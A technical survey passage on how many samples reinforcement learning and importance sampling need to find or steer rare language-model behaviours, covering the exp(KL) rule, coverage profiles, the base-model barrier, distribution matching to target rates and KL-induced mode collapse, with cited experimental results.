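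An effective sample size computed from the sample itself can be misleading. When the 100 responses contain no "Not sure", all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, its maximum, even though the sample has missed the behaviour.

### The exp(KL) rule and where it fails

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in many settings about exp(KL(target‖base)) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. The result requires the log density ratios of responses drawn from the target to stay close to their average, which is the KL divergence.

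More exactly, suppose N = exp(KL + t) for some positive t, and the quantity to estimate lies between 0 and 1. The average error is then at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log density ratio > KL + t/2)

with the probability taken under the target. A matching result shows that the estimate is likely to be poor when N is well below exp(KL), again if the log ratios are concentrated. These bounds apply when the density ratios are known exactly, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar pair for self-normalised weights.

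The condition tends to hold when a shift consists of many small, independent changes. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between a formal and an informal word, and the base model chooses the formal word 50% of the time and the target 70%. (Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example with coin tosses.) The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 samples. A calculation based on the variance of the estimate would give about 2.8 million, far more than necessary. The rule is still rough at this length, because the log ratio typically varies by about 3.9 around its average of 8.2. With 10,000 choices, the average is 823 and the typical variation is only 39.

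The exp(KL) rule fails for a single rare behaviour. Raising the behaviour's probability from one in a million to one half takes a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, and exp(6.2) is about 500. But 500 samples have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing the behaviour at all, and the first occurrence takes a million samples on average. The rule fails because no response has a log ratio near 6.2. The log ratio is 13.1 for the half of the target's responses that show the behaviour and −0.7 for the rest.

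The theorem still holds in this case, but its bound on the error becomes useful only at around 500 million samples, which is more than the estimate needs. The effective sample size is a better guide. For N samples it is about N/250,000, so a million samples count as about four. If those million samples contain no example of the behaviour, the estimated rate is zero. With one example it is 50%, and with two it is 67%. A hundred million samples would reduce the typical error to about 2.5 percentage points.

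How badly the rule fails depends on the rate the developer wants to reach. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million:

| Target rate | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Chance that exp(KL) samples contain the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.082 | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 6.2 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 63% |

The rule works in the last row because every response in that target has the same density ratio. It is least accurate in the first row, where it implies that a single sample is nearly enough. That is true only if an error of one percentage point is acceptable, because an estimate of zero is off by that much. Anyone who cares about the behaviour needs an error that is small relative to 1%.

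Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for this purpose, which restricts the target to responses that show the behaviour. If those responses keep their relative frequencies from the base model, the restricted target has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model, where p is the starting rate. The required sample size is therefore about 1/p, or a million in every row of the table.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, explain why the average log ratio can mislead. They show that, over a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the estimates converge exactly when the density ratio of a response drawn from the target, divided by N, tends to zero in probability. In the one-half example, half of the target's responses have a density ratio of 500,000, so N has to be much larger than 500,000. They also give a cruder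 sufficient condition that needs no assumption about concentration, which is that ln N is much larger than the KL divergence. In this example, the logarithm of a million is 13.8, a little over twice the KL divergence of 6.2.

The usual diagnostics for whether a sample is large enough are unreliable because they depend on the same responses that the sample is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common test, which is passed once the estimated variance is small enough, will very probably be passed by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead using the share of the total weight that belongs to the single heaviest response, averaged over repeated samples. They expect this to work in many natural cases, but they give a counterexample in which the base distribution is uniform over a large number of points and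 the target puts about half its probability on one of them. With a million points, this is almost exactly the case of raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of one half. Until the sample happens to include that point, the heaviest response's share is misleadingly small.

A different definition of effective sample size does not help either. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes dividing N by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For a million responses with one example of the behaviour, this gives 2,000, compared with 4 for the usual definition. The smaller figure is more realistic, since the whole estimate depends on a single response.

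### The coverage profile

If the average log ratio hides the difficulty, a natural alternative is to look at the whole distribution of ratios. Chen and colleagues do this with the coverage measure introduced earlier, which they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = P( target(y | x) / base(y | x) ≥ N )

where y is drawn from the target. Lower values mean better coverage. For the behaviour raised from one in a million to one half, the profile is 0.5 for every N from 1 to 500,000 and zero beyond that.

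Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this probability determines how far best-of-N sampling falls short of the target's success rate. The example fits their result. If only the behaviour counts as success, the target succeeds half the time and best-of-1,000 about 0.1% of the time, so the shortfall is almost exactly the profile's value of 0.5. Best-of-1,000,000 succeeds 63% of the time, so it has no shortfall.

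KL divergence gives only a weak upper bound on the profile, Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e). For a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, the bound guarantees a profile below 0.1 only once N reaches about 10²⁷, although the true profile reaches zero just above N = 500,000.

Chen and colleagues mainly study pretraining, where the target is the distribution that produced the training text. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to text from that distribution. Cross-entropy equals KL(data‖model) plus a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it has the same weakness as KL. A few texts to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate it, and over whole sequences it tends to grow with length.

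Suppose an event occurs in one text in 10,000 and never appears in a training set of 1,000 texts. A model that matches the observed frequencies gives the event probability zero, so KL(data‖model) is infinite. But the coverage profile is at most 1 in 10,000, because the model covers everything else.

Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and compared checkpoints. KL divergence from the data kept improving during training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but the profile predicted it better when N was large. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to task length, but the profile did not. The models were small, the task was synthetic, and the experiments computed the profile from the data's true probabilities, which are unknown for ordinary text.

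Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing between saved models without those probabilities. The developer compares each model with every rival, counting the held-out texts to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. Each model's score is its highest count against any rival, and the model with the lowest score wins. In the graph task, the tournament selected models with better pass@N than selecting by lowest KL divergence did.

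A good profile on general text is no evidence that best-of-N will produce a rare behaviour. In the example of the missing event, the profile is excellent because the event makes up only 1 in 10,000 texts and so barely affects it. If that event is the behaviour of interest, the developer has to compute the profile for a target in which it is common.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N. They cite evidence that current reinforcement learning methods can also fail without coverage, but they regard the minimal conditions for success as unknown. They add that requiring coverage of whole responses may be stricter than necessary when only the final answer matters, since a model can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning.

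### Samples and feedback as separate costs

Reinforcement learning could in principle search more efficiently than best-of-N, since it can use what it learned from earlier responses to decide what to try next. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how much this can help. It keeps separate counts of the responses that have to be scored and the responses drawn from a model. The distinction matters when scoring means paying an expert or running a slow proof checker.

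The models are exponential tiltings of the base model, and the score is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response. Training adjusts only the weights. The measure of coverage is the largest density ratio between the optimal model and the base model. Like the multiplier on the odds, this ratio can't exceed exp(R/β).

An ordinary method that scores whatever the current model produces may need as many scores as this largest ratio. Earlier research had shown that with deliberate exploration, the number of scores grows only with d and the desired accuracy. Foster and colleagues prove that exploration can't remove the number of samples' dependence on the largest ratio in the same way. Their proof uses one prompt with a single hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm can find this response by searching through the possible weights, which takes a number of attempts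 exponential in d, or by drawing from the base model until the response appears. When d is large and rewards are scaled so that R = 1, any algorithm that doesn't score a sizeable fraction of all possible responses needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of the largest ratio and exp(1/(2β)). This holds even if the algorithm may sample from any model in the family.

The SpannerSampling algorithm needs few scores, and its sample count grows polynomially with the largest ratio. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already collected. It then fits a reward model to the scores and uses it to filter further samples from the base model. This reduces the number of scores needed by using more samples, which are easier to obtain, but the algorithm still has to draw the rare response.

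This guarantee concerns the value of the KL-regularised objective. As in the earlier example, missing a one-in-a-million behaviour can lower that value by as little as 0.002, so an algorithm can be within 0.01 of the optimum without ever finding the behaviour.

Foster and colleagues find a faster way to search when the algorithm can return to a partial response and try different continuations. Under an additional assumption about the form of the optimal model, the number of samples depends on the largest density ratio for a single token, so the search avoids the compounding across tokens that makes a per-token limit such a weak safeguard.

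### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, ask a similar question about policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. They derive explicit counts of the rewards a developer needs, in a setting simple enough to allow proofs.

The model writes a response of T tokens, each from a vocabulary of k. As in Foster and colleagues' work, the features are fixed and training changes only a final set of weights. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. Under the margin assumption, some set of weights, scaled to length one, gives the correct next token a score at least γ above every other token whenever the preceding tokens are correct. A larger γ makes the task easier to learn.

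Let α be the base model's probability for the correct response to a prompt. For prompts where α is not tiny, a version of policy gradient can raise the probability of a correct response to 1 − ε with a number of reward queries of order

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm first tries a response from the current model. If that is wrong, it draws from an equal mixture of the base model and uniformly random text until it finds the correct response or reaches a limit. The margin assumption keeps the number of such failures to around 1/γ², and each requires about 1/α further attempts. The 1/ε term comes from the number of prompts needed to make the remaining errors rare.

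With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the expression gives 20,000 queries when α is 1 in 100 and about 100 million when α is 1 in a million. Constants and logarithms could change both figures substantially, but the second figure grows in direct proportion to 1/α.

In a real set of prompts, α varies from prompt to prompt, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile at ε as, roughly, the value of α that the base model exceeds on all but a share ε of the prompts. Suppose α is 1 in 100 on 95% of prompts and no better than random guessing on the other 5%. For an error of 10%, the quantile is 1 in 100, because the model can fail on all the hard prompts and still meet the target. For an error of 1%, it has to succeed on some of them, and the quantile falls to 1/kᵀ, the probability of guessing the whole response at random. With k = 32 possible tokens and T = 128 positions, kᵀ is about 10¹⁹³.

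Below a certain error, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response, which is the barrier in the paper's subtitle. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound for any learner that receives a reward only for the complete response, so a better algorithm of this kind can't remove the barrier in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't easily avoid it either. In their model, pretraining on fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples can leave the quantile at the level of random guessing, while pretraining on comfortably more than that brings the error down to about ε without any reinforcement learning.

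The barrier disappears if a reward after every token correctly shows whether the response so far is right. The algorithm can then try tokens at the first position until one is accepted, keep it, and move to the second. In the worst case, the search takes about k × T attempts per response instead of kᵀ, or 4,096 instead of 10¹⁹³. With a base model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the search takes only slightly more than one attempt per token on average.

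Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested both kinds of reward on a synthetic task with 32 clusters of prompts. After pretraining, the correct response had a probability below 10⁻¹² at the centres of four clusters. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient with 1,024 fresh prompts per step. With rewards for complete responses, none of the four clusters improved and the overall error levelled off. With step-by-step rewards, the average probability of a correct response in these clusters rose and the error continued to fall. The lack of improvement with complete-response rewards is unsurprising, because about four million sampled responses had practically no chance of including a success with a probability below 10⁻¹². Improvement on the other clusters could have carried over to these four, but in this task it did not.

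### Which assumptions real models break

The clearest difference is that real training changes the whole network, including the features these theorems hold fixed. Training on easier prompts can therefore raise the probability of success on harder ones before the model has ever succeeded on them. The lower bounds don't rule this out because they are worst-case results, meaning that for any algorithm, some task requires the stated number of queries. They don't establish that mathematics problems, or a particular unwanted behaviour, are such tasks.

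Most behaviours can also be expressed in many different texts. A model can decline a request in thousands of ways, and there are usually several ways to prove a theorem. The relevant α is therefore the total probability of all the responses that would earn the reward. For most fluent text, 1/kᵀ is also far too pessimistic, because a pretrained model is very different from a generator that picks tokens uniformly at random.

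Other departures from the theorems' assumptions increase the number of samples needed. Real rewards contain errors, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy rewards and tasks without a clean margin as open problems. Their step-by-step result also assumes a perfectly accurate reward for every partial response, which few tasks offer, although less exact forms of partial credit can also help training find rare successes. Their basic guarantee requires the sampling distribution to give the correct response a probability of at least α throughout training. The algorithm in their proof ensures this by continuing to draw from the base model. Ordinary on-policy training draws only from the current model, so if rewards for other responses push the correct one's probability from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100,000, the expected number of samples before it appears grows a hundredfold.

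It is also hard to tell from a modest sample whether a real model has reached the barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, drawing 64 responses to each. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over much of the range, but both estimates fell to zero for the hardest problems. They take this as a sign that post-training didn't extend the model beyond what the base model could already do. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. They also sampled with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50, so truncation may have removed some correct solutions. The zeros are therefore compatible both with success rates of 1%, which are easy to amplify under the theorems, and with rates so low that no training run would ever sample a success.

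## Experiments that steer a behaviour to a chosen rate

Some goals apply to a collection of responses rather than to any single one. For example, a developer may want half of a model's biographies to be about women, or a third of its programs to be in Java. In theory, exponential tilting can reach any rate between zero and one at the lowest possible KL divergence, provided that the behaviour has some probability to begin with. Trained networks, however, have often missed their target rates, sometimes by a wide margin.

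### From a target rate to a target distribution

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) first work out which distribution they want, then train a model to imitate it.

The desired rate is set by a moment constraint, which fixes the average of some feature of the text. For the biographies, the feature φ is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and the constraint sets its average to 0.5. Khalifa and colleagues call a constraint pointwise if the required average is 1, meaning every text must have the feature, and distributional if the average lies between 0 and 1. A developer can combine the two, for example by requiring every biography to be about a scientist and half of them to be about women.

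Many distributions satisfy a given set of constraints. A model that alternated between one memorised biography of a woman and one of a man would satisfy the first. Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the smallest KL(target‖base) among all those that meet the constraints. For distributional constraints this is normally an exponential tilting of the base model, with one coefficient λ per feature:

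target(y) = base(y) × exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)) / Z

An identity shows that it is the only solution. For any distribution c that meets the constraints,

KL(c‖base) = KL(c‖target) + KL(target‖base)

so every other candidate is further from the base model by exactly its own distance from the target. For a pointwise constraint, the solution reduces to filtering, with weight zero on every text that lacks the feature.

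With one yes-or-no feature, λ is the target log-odds minus the starting log-odds. The base model in these experiments was GPT-2 adapted to Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Raising that to 50% requires a λ of about 2.53, which multiplies the odds by 12.5 and gives a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the base model.

This shortcut doesn't work for several features at once, because changing one λ also changes the other rates. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model and use self-normalised importance weights to compute each feature's weighted average as a function of the λs. They then adjust the λs by gradient descent until the averages match the targets. This works only if the sample contains examples of each feature. A sample of 10,240 texts, the size used in a follow-up study, contains about 150 examples of a feature with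 a rate of 1.5%. It would almost certainly contain no examples of a one-in-a-million feature, so no λ could be fitted for that feature.

The fitted formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't generate text. In the second part, Khalifa and colleagues train a copy of the base model to minimise KL(target‖model). At each step they draw texts from a proposal model, weight each text by its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and raise the copy's log probability for that text in proportion to the weight. The proposal starts as the base model. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the current proposal is, it becomes the new proposal.

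Updating the proposal matters most for rare features. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appear in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. The fixed proposal was much slower, and the gap widened for rarer words. The first examples still have to come from the base model, which gives one useful text per 10,000 samples for a word at 1 in 10,000. Once the proposal has been updated enough to produce the word in 1% of its texts, it gives one per 100.

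### The rates that training reached

In the purely distributional experiments, the trained models reached these rates:

| Feature | Starting rate | Target | Rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (alone) | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The last four rows come from a single model with four simultaneous constraints. Four other models each had to write only about one profession, with women in half of the biographies. The share of biographies about the chosen profession started between 1.2% and 17.5% and ended between 74.7% and 92.9%. Science again had the lowest share both before and after fine-tuning. The share of biographies about women ended between 28.8% and 37.7%.

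Every feature in the table covered between 74% and 78% of the distance from its starting log-odds to its target. In percentage points the misses differ more, with science 20 points from its target and art 8, which makes rarer features look harder to steer. With so few features, the similarity in log-odds may be a coincidence, but it fits a process that stops early for every feature better than one that fails on rare features in particular.

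Part of the shortfall may come from how λ was fitted. Khalifa and colleagues stop fitting when the squared distance between the weighted averages and the targets falls below 0.01. With one constraint, that allows an error of 10 percentage points, so the fitted target for women could have been as low as 40%. The tolerance can't explain the science result, where the squared error is about 0.04 on that feature alone.

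The network's limited ability to imitate the target is another likely cause. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on most of them. The model with the lowest loss on held-out examples produced the word only 56% of the time. The rate rose further only as the model began to memorise its training data. To match the filtered distribution exactly, a model would have to multiply each next-token probability by the chance that the finished text will contain "amazing" if that token is chosen, and then rescale. That chance depends on how many tokens remain, and near the end of a text that still lacks the word, the model would have to produce it. A few thousand examples may not be enough to learn this.

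### Why a fixed reward misses a chosen rate

Ordinary reward maximisation has no target rate. If every biography of a woman earns a reward of 1, maximising the reward favours a model that writes only about women. With a KL penalty, the final rate depends on β and the starting odds, as given by the odds rule.

With β at about 0.396, this reward would move the biography model from 7.4% to exactly 50%. Suppose the developer uses the same reward and β on prompts that name an occupation, and the base model writes about women 60% of the time for nurses and 1% for footballers. The optimum then gives 95% for nurses and 11% for footballers. Reaching 50% on both would take a reward of about −0.16 for nurses and 1.82 for footballers. The average over all prompts can therefore be 50% even when nearly every prompt is far from 50%. Khalifa and colleagues' method has the same limitation if the constraint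 covers only the overall average.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, compared three approaches on six pointwise tasks with GPT-2. One maximised the reward alone, one added a KL penalty, and one was Khalifa and colleagues' method with an adjustment that reduces noise in the gradient. The target was 100% in every case. Each cell gives the rate reached and KL(trained‖base):

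| Required property | Reward alone | Reward with KL penalty | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "amazing" | 100%, 78 nats | 82%, 5.9 nats | 69%, 4.7 nats |
| The word "WikiLeaks" | 100%, 117 nats | 68%, 6.0 nats | 77%, 7.5 nats |
| A science word | 100%, 67 nats | 100%, 5.9 nats | 54%, 2.1 nats |
| A politics word | 100%, 65 nats | 100%, 5.9 nats | 49%, 1.4 nats |
| Positive sentiment | 100%, 80 nats | 98%, 6.0 nats | 60%, 1.9 nats |
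| Negative sentiment | 100%, 70 nats | 95%, 6.0 nats | 51%, 1.6 nats |

Training on reward alone always reached the target, but it moved the model much further from the base model than necessary. For "amazing", it ended 78 nats away, while filtering would have required only about 6. The models trained with a KL penalty all ended near 6 nats because the training code adjusted β to hold the divergence there. That was more than enough for the common properties. The filtered distribution for "WikiLeaks" is about 8.5 nats from the base model, so no method could have got beyond about 77% with 6 nats. Distribution matching stayed closer to the base model than the KL-penalty models did on five of the six tasks, but it also fell further short of 100% on those five.

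The noise adjustment subtracts from each text's weight a constant multiple of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the text and the proposal's, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. It made small batches usable. With batches of 256 texts, the adjusted method reached 50% on "amazing" after a million samples, while the original method never reached that rate. The adjustment had a modest effect on final rates. For the politics words, the rate was lower with the adjustment (49%) than without it (58%), although the model also drifted less.

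Korbak and colleagues ran the reward-based methods only on these pointwise tasks because they consider these methods unable to handle a target such as 50%. This is true when the reward is chosen without reference to the starting rate, but once λ is known, a reward of λφ with β = 1 gives the KL-regularised objective the same optimum as Khalifa and colleagues' target. The two methods would then differ only in the direction of the divergence that training minimises, which is KL(model‖target) for the penalised reward and KL(target‖model) for distribution matching. The experiments do not show how well such a calibrated reward would work.

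### Rewards that depend on the current rate

Letting the reward change as the rate changes also avoids the dependence on starting odds. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt, sorts them into categories, and compares each category's share with its target. Responses in underrepresented categories get a positive reward, and those in overrepresented categories get a negative one. The reward is zero when the shares match their targets.

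The size of the correction depends on which measure of distance the developer wants to reduce. With P* as the target share and P as the current share, the rewards for a target of 20% are:

| Distance to reduce | Reward | If P is 6.25% | If P is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | P* − P | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| KL(target‖model) | P*/P − 1 | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| KL(model‖target) | ln P* − ln P | 1.16 | −0.92 |
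| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln( (P* + P) / 2P ) | 0.37 | −0.18 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it treats them symmetrically. The reward for squared difference cannot exceed 1, while the other rewards keep growing as a wanted category becomes rarer.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested all four on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They steered the language in which it solved mathematics problems (English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French) and the programming language of its code (Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript). The uniform target assigned 20% to each category. The peaked target assigned 0% to two categories, including the model's usual choice, and a third to each of the other three. The reward also included a term for correct answers.

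All four rewards came close to the uniform target, but their results differed more on the peaked target. On programming, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from the peaked target was 0.0059 nats with the reward based on KL(model‖target) and 0.0949 nats with the one based on squared difference. If the three wanted languages were equally common, these figures would mean that just under 2% of programs were still in an unwanted language with the KL reward and about 25% with the squared-difference reward.

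No divergence was best in every experiment. KL(model‖target) gave the closest match in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, but KL(target‖model) was best by every measure in a separate test where the model only had to name one of five valid answers, such as one of the five oceans. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) by Go, Korbak and colleagues, an earlier extension of Khalifa and colleagues' framework, also found no universally best choice, though the Jensen–Shannon divergence often outperformed KL(target‖model), which Khalifa and colleagues had used.

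Typical accuracy was between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points lower after training towards target rates than after training on correctness alone, partly because the targets moved responses away from the languages in which the model does best. Training on correctness alone also changed the mix of languages, although it set no target for language. Starting from a near-uniform mixture, the models drifted mostly to Chinese on one mathematics dataset, to Spanish on the other, and back to Python on programming.

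These results are weaker evidence about rare behaviours than they may seem. The original model wrote almost all its mathematics in English and almost all its code in Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on supplied text to make all five categories reachable, which left each at close to 20%. Reinforcement learning then maintained or adjusted a mixture that was already balanced.

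Even from that start, some runs let a wanted category fall below 2% of responses. At 2%, a group of 16 responses has a 72% chance of containing no example of it, and a response that isn't sampled can't earn a reward, however large the formula would make it. If all 16 responses fall into one category, which is when steering is most needed, they receive the same distributional reward. GRPO scores each response relative to its group's average, so that reward then provides no steering signal.

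### Loss of diversity under a KL penalty

A model can reach the target rate on one feature and lose variety in everything else. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a KL-penalised reward to write very positive text, two sentences made up 7,978 of 10,000 samples. One was a message thanking the reader for supporting journalism. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents such a collapse, fails to prevent it or helps cause it.

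GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is at fault, so that a perfect training algorithm would also lose diversity. Their argument rests on the ratio of two responses' probabilities at the optimum:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β at 0.001, if one response scores 0.01 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 22,000. When two responses have equal rewards, as all correct answers do under right-or-wrong scoring, this factor is one and the ratio is the same as in the base model. If the base model produces one correct proof 99 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of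 β.

The first effect explains collapse better than the second because it destroys variety that the base model had. The second only preserves an existing imbalance, so it can explain the journalism sentences only if GPT-2 already strongly favoured them among its very positive texts. If GPT-2 didn't, the fine-tuned model was far from the optimum of its training objective.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a positive probability whenever the base model does. Both claims are correct under their own definitions of collapse. The proof concerns the distribution's support, while GX-Chen and colleagues' argument concerns how concentrated the probability is, which matters more to anyone working with samples.

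GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. According to their project page, it raises the reward of good responses that the base model rarely gives, using a good response with a high base probability as the reference point. Under the formula above, two responses end up equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the log of their base-probability ratio, so this difference sets the size of the bonus. For correct answers with base probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.46 at β = 0.1, but only 0.0046 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diverse output with no loss of quality for language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and for a model that designs molecules. MARA can only give the bonus to responses sampled during training, so it evens out the probabilities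 of the good ones among them but does not find new ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. Its method divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. If training treats that divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, the update raises the sum of r(y) ln π(y), which is largest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. Rewards of 1, 1 and 2 would give 25%, 25% and 50%, whatever the starting probabilities. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its base. But an outcome with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million samples, with its reward multiplied by a million, so the gradient would be extremely noisy.

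As a third diagnosis, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that standard methods implicitly minimise KL(model‖target), which tolerates a model that covers only one of several good solutions. Minimising KL(target‖model) would penalise such gaps, but it requires samples from the target, so they approximate it within each group of sampled responses. They add a loss that compares each response's target share, proportional to exp(r/α), with the model's relative preference among the same responses, adjusted for length. Here r is the reward, and α sets how sharply the target favours high rewards.

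Li and colleagues tested this on hard combinatorial puzzles, such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions of very different quality. The average quality score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text puzzles, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. The gain on mathematics was 2.0%. These results don't establish that the direction of the divergence was the cause, because the new loss also changes the target. Equally good responses in a group get equal shares instead of keeping their base-model proportions. The loss also replaces the KL divergence with the squared difference for numerical stability.

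GX-Chen and colleagues examine a related but different change, which is to reverse the KL penalty towards the base model. A developer who maximises the average reward minus β × KL(base‖trained) gets the optimum

π(y) = β × π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their base-model proportions, and as β shrinks, the probability again concentrates on the highest rewards. The usual intuition that this direction of KL covers all the good solutions applies to a distance from the target. It doesn't carry over to a penalty for leaving the base model.

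### Weighted examples and negative examples

A developer can also try to set a rate by weighting some training examples more than others. Byrd and Lipton tested such weights on classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). The weights changed the predictions early in training, but their effect faded as training continued. Penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not.

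The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Once it classifies them all correctly and with confidence, every loss is close to zero, and multiplying a loss by 10 makes little difference. In a language model, the effect of the weights depends on whether the examples answer the same prompt. Suppose the training set has 93 biographies of men and 7 of women, all answering one prompt. The model can't give each biography a probability of one, so the optimal probabilities depend on the weights. A weight of 13.3 on each biography of a woman makes the optimal rate of women 50%. If every biography answers a different prompt, a network that memorises the data can make all 100 nearly certain, whatever their positive weights. The rate on new prompts then depends on how the network generalises.

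Khalifa and colleagues drew fresh samples at every training step, which leaves the model less to memorise. A weight of zero also differs from a small one, because an excluded text has no influence however long training lasts.

Lowering a behaviour's rate requires only a small KL divergence. Removing "Not sure" from the museum model's answers, for example, takes about 0.01 nats. The difficulty is removing it without disturbing the rest of the distribution. A loss that only pushes down the probability of bad examples doesn't specify where the freed probability should go.

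Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi's *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) introduced targeted negative training, which specifies a target distribution for each token position. An annotator marks the unwanted tokens in the model's own outputs. At each marked position, the target gives the unwanted token zero probability and rescales the original model's probabilities for the others. At every other position, the target is the original model's distribution. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between removing the unwanted behaviour and preserving the rest than earlier losses for negative examples.

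Rescaling token by token isn't quite the same as filtering whole responses. Suppose a model starts its responses with either of two words equally often, and one leads to a curse 90% of the time while the other never does. Filtering out responses that contain a curse would reduce the share starting with the first word to about 9%, while token-level rescaling would leave it at 50% and change only what follows. Both methods need examples of the behaviour, so if it is very rare, the developer may have nothing to train on, even though removing it would require almost no KL divergence.

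## Experiments that set a behaviour's starting probability

In the steering experiments, researchers mostly used each behaviour's existing starting rate. To learn how much that rate matters, they have to vary it and run the same reinforcement learning from each version of the model.

### One sentence at several starting rates

Clay and colleagues varied the starting probability of a film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get", by preparing three versions of each of four Qwen models. The first was the unmodified model. They made the second, the raised version, by supervised fine-tuning on film dialogue in which one example in five was the quotation. They trained the third, the suppressed version, to make the quotation less probable.

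They then trained every version with a sparse reward. A response containing the quotation earned 1, or as little as 0.5 if it also contained other text, and any other response earned nothing. Rates before and after this training, each from 10,000 samples, were:

| Model | Unmodified version | Raised version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
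| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

All four suppressed versions were at 0.00% both before and after.

The training objective can't explain why the two smallest unmodified models did so badly. Going from 3.52% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about 27,000. With the same reward and penalty, the odds rule gives an optimum of about 99% for both models. They ended at 10.0% and 0.71%, so training stopped far short of it.

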